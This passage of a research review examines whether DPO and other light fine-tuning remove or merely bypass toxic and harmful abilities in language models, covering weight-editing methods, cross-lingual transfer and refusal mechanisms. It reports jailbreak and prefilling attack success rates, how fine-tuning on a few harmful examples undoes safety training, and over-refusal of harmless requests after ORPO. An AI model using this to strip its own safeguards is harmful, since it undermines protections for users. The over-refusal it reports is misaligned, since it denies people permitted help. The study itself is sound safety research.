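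$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

This undoes 31% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 and less than 2% in Gemma. If DPO's whole effect lay along a single direction, one might expect far more of the toxicity to return.

However, projecting out a direction can undo only part of a shift along it. Suppose the original state has a component of −2 along $\hat d$, and DPO adds 3, which makes it +1. Subtracting the shift would restore −2, but projection sets the component to 0, which undoes only one of the three units. A result of 31% is therefore possible even if DPO only added a fixed vector.

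The Gemma result is harder to explain with a single direction. Projecting the direction out changed nothing. For a single direction to explain this, the shift would have to leave the component along it near zero in almost every block, which would be quite a coincidence. More likely, the average direction accounts for little of the effect in Gemma, even though toxicity pairs are a favourable case for the one-direction explanation. A direct test would be to subtract the average shift at its actual size, as Raina and colleagues did with Llama 2, and score the toxicity of the output.

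REPO does no better than DPO on this test in GPT-2, where the projection undoes 33% of REPO's reduction in toxicity. This is evidence against complete erasure. The projection gives the model only one vector per block. That vector may itself favour some toxic words, but it can't supply everything the model needs to write toxic sentences, so most of what the model needs must have survived REPO.

### Does DPO change toxic neurons the most?

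Sepahvand and colleagues also measured the absolute change in each neuron's activation on toxic prompts. Under both DPO and REPO, neurons whose value vectors point most strongly towards or away from the toxicity probe change the most, and neutral ones change little. REPO changes the neurons most aligned with toxicity much more than DPO does.

This can be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding of almost no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment, because they kept the sign of each shift, so increases and decreases can cancel out. Suppose two strongly aligned neurons shift by +0.2 and −0.2, two strongly anti-aligned ones do the same, and neutral neurons shift by 0.02. The strongly aligned and anti-aligned neurons change ten times as much as the neutral ones, but the signed correlation is zero.

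The near-zero correlation still limits how consistent the changes can be. If the 2,000 most aligned neurons in GPT-2 medium had all become less active, and the 2,000 most anti-aligned more active, each by a fifth of a standard deviation, the correlation would be about 0.02, five times the measured value. This estimate assumes that alignments follow a bell curve. So DPO seems to affect these neurons most, but it doesn't reliably shift their average activations in the direction that would reduce toxicity.

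Neurons that promote or suppress swear words probably fire more on toxic text, which gives them more room to change, and the U shape may also simply reflect this. Dividing each neuron's change by its usual activation would show whether DPO affects these neurons disproportionately.

### Projecting toxicity out of the weights

Another approach skips training and edits the value vectors directly. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, call their method ProFS. They run 500 toxic and benign sentence pairs through the model and, at each of the upper layers, subtract the benign sentence's state from the toxic one's. They then remove the part of these differences that lies along the average benign state and apply singular value decomposition to the rest. In GPT-2 medium, the top two directions promote mainly swear words. If $t_1, \dots, t_k$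 are the chosen directions, the edit changes every value vector in the layer to

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_i \cdot t_j)\, t_j$$

After this, the layer's neurons can't write anything along those directions, whatever their activations. This is much more thorough than switching off the most toxic neurons. When Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) set the activations of the 500 neurons most aligned with toxicity to zero in *Projecting Out the Malice*, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They argue that the remaining neurons can together rebuild the same directions, which fits the distributed effect that Yang and colleagues found.

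Protecting the average benign state, which mostly encodes common words and punctuation, is essential. When Uppaal and colleagues included this step, toxicity fell from 48.0% to 26.8% and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense.

In the same study, DPO trained on 2,000 pairs lowered toxicity only to 36.4%, a reduction of 24%. Yang and colleagues' DPO run, with up to 24,576 pairs, cut GPT-2's toxicity by 61%. The study's comparison therefore shows that ProFS needs less data than DPO, but not that it can reduce toxicity further. Duan and colleagues, who also trained DPO on 2,000 pairs, got mixed results. Toxicity was lower with ProFS than with DPO in Gemma-2-9B (0.231 against 0.291) but slightly higher in Llama-3.1-8B (0.296 against 0.275).

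Their variant, GLOSS, uses one set of directions for all layers and selects those whose top tokens appear on a list of offensive words. It reduced toxicity more than DPO and ProFS did in all four models of the main comparison, but left perplexity higher than DPO did in each. Removing random directions instead left toxicity almost unchanged, so damage to the model doesn't explain the effect.

"Robust" in the title of Uppaal and colleagues' paper refers to robustness to mislabelled data. When they swapped the toxic and benign labels in half of the pairs, ProFS still brought toxicity down to 28.2%, while DPO made the model more toxic, at 51.4%. ProFS tolerates the swaps because swapping a pair only reverses the sign of its difference, and singular vectors don't depend on those signs. It finds an axis along which toxic and benign text differ and removes the whole axis, so it doesn't need to know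 which end is toxic. Uppaal and colleagues don't report whether light retraining brings the toxicity back.

### Is the edit a cleaner version of DPO?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. They use a simplified model in which one matrix $W$ stands between the state $x$ and the token vectors, so that the score of token $y$ is $e_y \cdot Wx$. At the start of training, their gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to

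$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big(e_{y_w} x_w^{\top} - e_{y_l} x_l^{\top}\big)$$

where $x_w$ and $x_l$ are the states from which the model predicts the preferred and dispreferred tokens. They assume that each state is a sum of common-word information, context and noise, and that toxic text adds a component in a few fixed directions. The gradient then contains those directions mixed with everything else, and the noise averages out only over many pairs. Singular value decomposition extracts the directions from far fewer.

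The derivation has some gaps. It drops the normalizers even though the two states differ. The toxic component also enters the formula through $x$, the matrix's input, but the edit restricts the matrix's output.

More convincing evidence comes from the real GPT-2, where Uppaal and colleagues computed DPO's first gradient for the value vectors in each layer and measured how much of it lies in the directions that ProFS removes. The share was well above that of a random matrix and grew in later layers and with more training pairs, so DPO starts by pushing the value vectors partly along those directions.

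ProFS changes value vectors much more along toxic directions than DPO does. If a value vector has a component of 2 along a toxic direction, ProFS sets that component to 0, while a DPO run that keeps the vector's cosine similarity to its original above 0.99 may leave the component close to 2.

### Should a model lose the concept of toxicity?

A model needs some representation of toxicity to moderate comments, explain why a remark is hurtful, or notice that its own draft is abusive, so erasing toxic representations may not be an improvement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the finding that DPO bypasses toxicity and draw nearly the opposite conclusion from REPO's designers. They suggest that if training can't easily remove the concept, it may be better to strengthen it.

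Researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model, on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. As the share of 4chan text grew, the models became better at detecting toxic statements. Probes on the attention heads also became more accurate, by about 0.9 percentage points on average, and more heads separated toxic from harmless text well.

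The models with 4chan data were more toxic at first, as one would expect. After DPO, the order reversed.

| Share of 4chan text | Toxicity after DPO (0–100) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 15.97 | 2.75 |

On a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model had a toxicity score of 31.15 without preference training, and the model trained with 10% toxic data from 4chan scored 46.08. DPO barely lowered the first score but cut the second by 72%. The clean model may have changed so little because the preference data covered general helpfulness and wasn't chosen for toxicity. With ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, adding 4chan data helped much less than it did with DPO, lowering the score from 28.00 with none to 25.78 with 10%.

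Li and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, which they define as the largest absolute cosine similarity between a concept's direction and that of any other concept. If toxicity has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with an unrelated topic, subtracting one unit of toxicity also subtracts 0.8 units of that topic. In their toy transformer, a rare pattern became less entangled as it appeared more often in the training data. Training on more toxic text may therefore make it possible to suppress toxicity with less effect on other concepts.

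The explanation is plausible, but the experiment with the real models doesn't measure entanglement directly. The models are also small, with two training runs for each mixture, and Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general figure. They report that the model trained with toxic data had some extra resistance to optimised jailbreak prompts when they also steered activations away from toxicity. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for that model and 46% for the clean one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time or more on both models.

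There is some evidence that a model can use what it has learned about toxicity. In the comparison by Duan and colleagues, having the model check its own output lowered toxicity to 0.243 in Qwen3-8B and 0.248 in Llama-3.1-8B. GLOSS, which edits the weights, reached 0.253 and 0.245. The self-check did about as well and left perplexity practically unchanged, but it takes extra computation, and anyone who runs the model themselves can skip it.

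None of this settles whether erasing toxic representations is a bad idea. Li and colleagues varied what a model learns in the first place, rather than removing a representation later. It may also be possible to stop a model from producing toxic text while leaving it able to recognise such text. After a ProFS edit, Mistral-7B could still describe the origin of a swear word and explain why slurs hurt people. Its answers repeated the offensive words from the questions, so the edit had made such words less likely, but the model could still use them. Uppaal and colleagues count this as a strength because they want the model to be able to discuss the subject.

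REPO carries a greater risk of damaging recognition, because it trains the model's internal state after an insult to resemble its state after a harmless phrase. The model might then miss the insult when asked to judge it, unless its earlier layers still carry the information to later tokens. Sepahvand and colleagues report that Gemma-2B scored 0.418 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before REPO and 0.422 after. MMLU hardly tests whether a model can recognize insults, so a better check would be to ask the trained model to classify toxic comments.

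## Do the findings extend to other languages, refusals and training methods?

Most experiments so far have used DPO to reduce toxicity in English text. Similar patterns appear in other languages, in models trained to refuse harmful requests, and after training that uses no preference pairs. This suggests that light fine-tuning in general (short runs at low learning rates), and not just DPO, blocks the use of an old ability without removing it.

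### English training lowers toxicity in 17 languages

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained six models on the English pairs that Lee and colleagues built. They tested each model on about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Korean. They generated 25 continuations for each prompt and scored them with Perspective API. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

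| Model | Weights trained | Before DPO | After DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | Adapter | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Adapter | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Adapter | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | Adapter | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

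The larger models improved less, but this may have nothing to do with size. Li, Yong and Bach trained them with low-rank adapters, which have less than 2% as many trainable weights as the full model.

They explain the transfer with what they call dual multilinguality. A toxic neuron's value vector promotes related words in many languages, and its key vector responds to toxic prompts in many languages. If DPO lowers the neuron's activation on English text, the activation falls in other languages too.

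They tested this in mGPT, which has 196,608 MLP neurons. They trained a toxicity probe on English comments and took the 100 value vectors closest to it. Of these, they kept the 36 whose neurons had positive average activations on English prompts. One of the 36 promotes sexual terms in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages. Another mostly promotes words for women and girls, which are not toxic in themselves.

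The causal test added a fixed offset to the neurons' activations. Raising the activations of four neurons associated with sexual vocabulary by 5 turned harmless continuations of "I want to" obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. Lowering the activations of all 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The same neurons were less active after DPO in every language.

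This is good evidence that a few neurons can raise or lower toxicity in many languages. Li, Yong and Bach also conclude that DPO's effect transfers *because* it suppresses these neurons, but that doesn't follow. A large negative offset pushes a neuron's activation far below −0.17, the lowest value the GeLU allows, so the neuron makes toxic words less likely at every token. DPO can't do that in mGPT because the GeLU still limits the activations. Testing the conclusion would require setting the 36 neurons to their average activations after DPO. Yang and colleagues' results in GPT-2 suggest that this would reproduce only part of the reduction in toxicity.

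The distributed account can also explain the transfer, but it too depends on representations that languages share. An offset learned from English text will make Korean insults rarer only if it also points away from those insults or from the internal states that lead to them.

Some evidence suggests that shared representations help detoxification transfer between languages. For each language, Li, Yong and Bach measured how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using mGPT's internal states, testing 200 pairs. Languages with better matching had larger reductions in toxicity, with a correlation of 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages improved most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. But those four languages also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, which could explain both the poor matching and the weak transfer.

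These results extend the bypass account beyond English, but they don't show that it is specific to DPO, because the experiment included no other training method. Li, Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning transferred poorly across languages, but that work trained models on a different task, rewriting toxic sentences. They also cite several studies in which training models to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly to other languages, so refusal may depend on something other than the shared toxic vocabulary.

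### Refusing a request is different from avoiding a word

A model can avoid swearing by lowering the scores of certain words wherever they might appear. That won't make it refuse harmful requests, because a harmful answer may contain no offensive words. Refusal has to depend on the combination of task and object in the request. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) give the example of "Design a bomb", which is unsafe, while "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs" are safe.

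To study how training achieves this, they built an artificial language in which each input combines operations with a string of symbols. Some combinations count as unsafe. They trained a small GPT first to carry out all the operations, then to answer unsafe inputs with a special "null" token. They compared three methods for the second step: supervised fine-tuning on the right answers, DPO, and an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the wrong answers without a reference model.

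All three produced the same kind of change. In the deeper layers, the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training. To find the cause, they looked at the first weight matrix $W$ of the MLP, whose rows are the neurons' key vectors. If training changes it by $\Delta W$, the neurons' inputs become

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

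The extra term $\Delta W x$ was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones, so a small weight change can act selectively. Lee and colleagues did not measure this kind of term in GPT-2 when they attributed the drop in toxic activations to the offset.

An intervention supports this explanation. When Jain, Lubana and colleagues added more than the full $\Delta W$ to the original weights, the supervised model resisted simulated jailbreaks better, and its performance on safe inputs held up. They also found that some jailbreaks work because they produce activations much like those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ hardly affects them. Simulated jailbreaks succeeded against a DPO-trained model 31.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on their type.

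That is a bypass in the broad sense, because the model can still carry out the unsafe operations, and training adds a change that diverts inputs the model classifies as unsafe. Supervised training and unlearning did the same, which suggests that light safety training in general works by bypass, with DPO as one of the stronger versions. Similar clusters appeared in two full-size models, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained those in several stages, so the clusters can't be attributed to any one method.

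### The first few tokens

Refusal also differs from detoxification in that a model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses, while a swear word can come up anywhere in a text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that 96% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 330 harmful instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the base model, which had no safety training, to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The same change reduced it from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma-7B. Safety training therefore only needed to make the models begin a refusal, because the base models could already continue one.

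Qi and colleagues then compared the base and chat models' predictions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was far larger at the first few tokens than later. This comparison includes every difference between the two models, such as how the chat model normally opens a reply, so the pattern alone doesn't show that safety training is shallow.

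Their other experiments are more convincing. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. In a longer run, the rate reached 88.9%, but it reached only 4.6% when the loss strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens.

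The DPO loss does not prevent this kind of shallowness. Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probabilities of the later tokens unchanged. The whole answer becomes 500 times less probable, a log-ratio of about −6.2. Lowering the log-probability of each of 62 tokens by 0.1 gives the same log-ratio and therefore the same loss. But in the first case, once the model has written the first token, it is as likely to finish the harmful answer as it was before training.

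Detoxification is probably less shallow in this sense. DPO cut toxicity by more than half in the toxicity studies even though many of the prompts were already toxic, which is a bit like starting a harmful answer for the model. Scoring each of the 20 generated tokens separately would show whether the effect fades as the text continues.

### What later work changed

Later studies have both explained and qualified the first-few-tokens finding. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that gradient descent on text that is easy to continue produces shallow refusals, whether the training objective is DPO or something else. Once a model has written "I cannot", the next tokens are highly predictable, and training changes near-certain predictions very little. The derivative of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$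 is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The training signal therefore concentrates on the early tokens, where the predictions are less certain.

DPO's effect continues past those tokens, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 on the paper's scale across three models. A staged training schedule raised the average to 9.0 and made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of an answer. Some suppression at these positions is expected because DPO trains on whole dispreferred answers. Supervised training on refusals never shows the model a harmful answer, so DPO's effect might reach further into an answer than that of supervised training. However, the test answers resembled the training data, so the figures may overstate how far the suppression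 generalizes.

Qi and colleagues had already shown that the training data can make a large difference. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary instructions and 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied to the model, the attack success rate fell from 57.0% before this training to 4.5% after it. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

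A model's internal state may also contain information that an answer is harmful even as the model keeps writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers and examined the model's internal state there. The later the marker came, the more easily a linear classifier could tell harmful text from harmless text. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer.

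For refusals, the evidence supports the view that light safety training in general produces bypass. DPO may extend the effect of this training further into the answer than supervised training does, but changing the training schedule or examples can extend it much more.

### Wrappers and spread-out changes

Lee and colleagues contrasted DPO's small, distributed changes with the localized "wrappers" that ordinary fine-tuning can produce. The term comes from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), where it means a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing ability.

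In their main experiment, a small GPT learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a". Fine-tuning then taught it to count "b", using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons made it count "a" again. The count of "a" could also still be read from its internal states. In such cases, the neurons responsible for the wrapper were often in the second half of the network.

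This setup strongly favors a wrapper because adding one is the easiest solution. In a related experiment, a higher learning rate and data without the shortcut changed the model's underlying computation more. The results therefore show what fine-tuning can do when an existing ability is nearly enough for the new task, as is arguably the case in safety training.

Their more realistic experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Fine-tuning taught the models to stop writing plot twists, and further training then tried to bring the twists back. Some of the models still wrote many twists after fine-tuning, but one method reduced them to 12% of stories. The experiment also included a control that the retraining tests of DPO and REPO lack, a model that had never seen stories with twists. It also started at 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, twists appeared in 44% or 56% of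 stories from the models fine-tuned with that method, depending on the learning rate used in fine-tuning, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 81% or 69%, compared with 44% for the control. The faster return suggests that the fine-tuned models had kept part of the ability.

The contrast between localized wrappers and DPO's distributed changes is less sharp than it seems, because the two groups measured different things. Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for the fewest neurons whose removal would restore the old behaviour, while Lee and colleagues looked at where the weights had changed. DPO looks localized by the first measure too, since amplifying seven neurons restored GPT-2's toxicity. Ordinary fine-tuning, in turn, changes weights throughout the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged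 in several public models, compared with 81.4% for DPO in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and 95.2% in the 70-billion version.

This comparison shows that a training method can change most of a model's weights and still leave its old abilities recoverable. It doesn't show that DPO inherently changes fewer weights, because DPO changed nearly all of them in models that had not first been fine-tuned on similar data.

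Refusal training may also do more than add a wrapper around a model's existing mechanisms. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on two simple copying tasks and then taught them to refuse one. Patching showed that refusal ran mainly through the components that had mattered most for the original tasks, not just through a change in how the model reads out its final answer. When both tasks relied on the same components, the model also began to refuse the harmless one. Fine-tuning can evidently reuse existing components as well as cover them up, although these toy tasks are far simpler than judging a real request.

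### Does the training objective change how a model refuses?

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The methods were ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, and ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO trains on preferred and dispreferred answers, but it adds its preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss and uses no reference model. The table shows how often 2,000 adversarial prompts succeeded.

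| Model | Before training | Supervised | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |

ORPO did best in all three models, but it was trained on different data, so the preference objective may not be the reason. Both supervised versions used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 pairs built from the safety data. ORPO also made the models refuse about a third of harmless requests that sound dangerous, although ordinary supervised training made them refuse more.

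Nguyen and colleagues compared the mechanisms by computing each model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions after ordinary supervised training and after ORPO, which adds preferences, were closer to each other than either was to the direction after training with written reasoning. This makes sense if the states come from the end of the prompt, because a model that reasons first doesn't have to determine whether to refuse by then.

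The parts of the network responsible for refusal depended partly on the model. In Llama, one attention head that works against refusal had the largest effect after supervised training, while after ORPO the effects were spread over many MLP layers. In Gemma, the effects were spread evenly after both methods. In Qwen, MLP layers had the largest effects after both methods. These details are uncertain, particularly in Gemma, where the ranking of components changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts (rank correlations of 0.45 for supervised training and 0.39 for ORPO).

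The comparison is evidence against a refusal mechanism unique to preference training, to the extent that ORPO is similar to DPO. It doesn't test whether any of the methods removes the underlying harmful abilities.

### DPO and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning differs from DPO in that the model trains on answers it has just written, not on a fixed set of pairs. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked for a corresponding difference inside models of about 7 billion parameters. For each connection between two parts of a network, they estimated how much the loss would change if they removed it:

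$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx -\nabla_H \mathcal{L} \cdot O$$

Here $O$ is the output of the earlier part and $H$ is the input of the later part. On the longest stretches of answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average connection strength rose 13% after GRPO in a DeepSeek model and 20% after PPO, another reinforcement learning method, in a Mistral model. It fell 1% after DPO in a Qwen model.

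Zhang and colleagues suggest that sampling new answers makes a model use pathways that training on fixed pairs leaves unused. That is plausible, but they tested each method on a different model with different training data. The gap between the methods also varied between tests. On a set of college mathematics problems, GRPO raised the average by only 2%, while DPO lowered it by 5%. After training with any of the methods, including DPO, the contributions generally became less concentrated in a few strong connections.

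DPO and reinforcement learning also change the weights in similar ways. Mukherjee and colleagues found that PPO left 80.8% of the weights unchanged in a Mistral model, almost the same share as DPO did in the smaller Tulu model. After DPO, GRPO and two other methods, the changes to individual weight matrices had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, though even tiny changes in a direction add to the rank.

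Neither study shows whether reinforcement learning leaves toxic or harmful abilities more intact than DPO does. Researchers could test this by training copies of the same model, one with each method, until they are equally non-toxic. They could then compare how much of the drop in toxicity is explained by patching the toxic neurons, and how quickly retraining brings the toxicity back. For now, the similar results from supervised training and unlearning are the best reason to think that bypass isn't specific to DPO.
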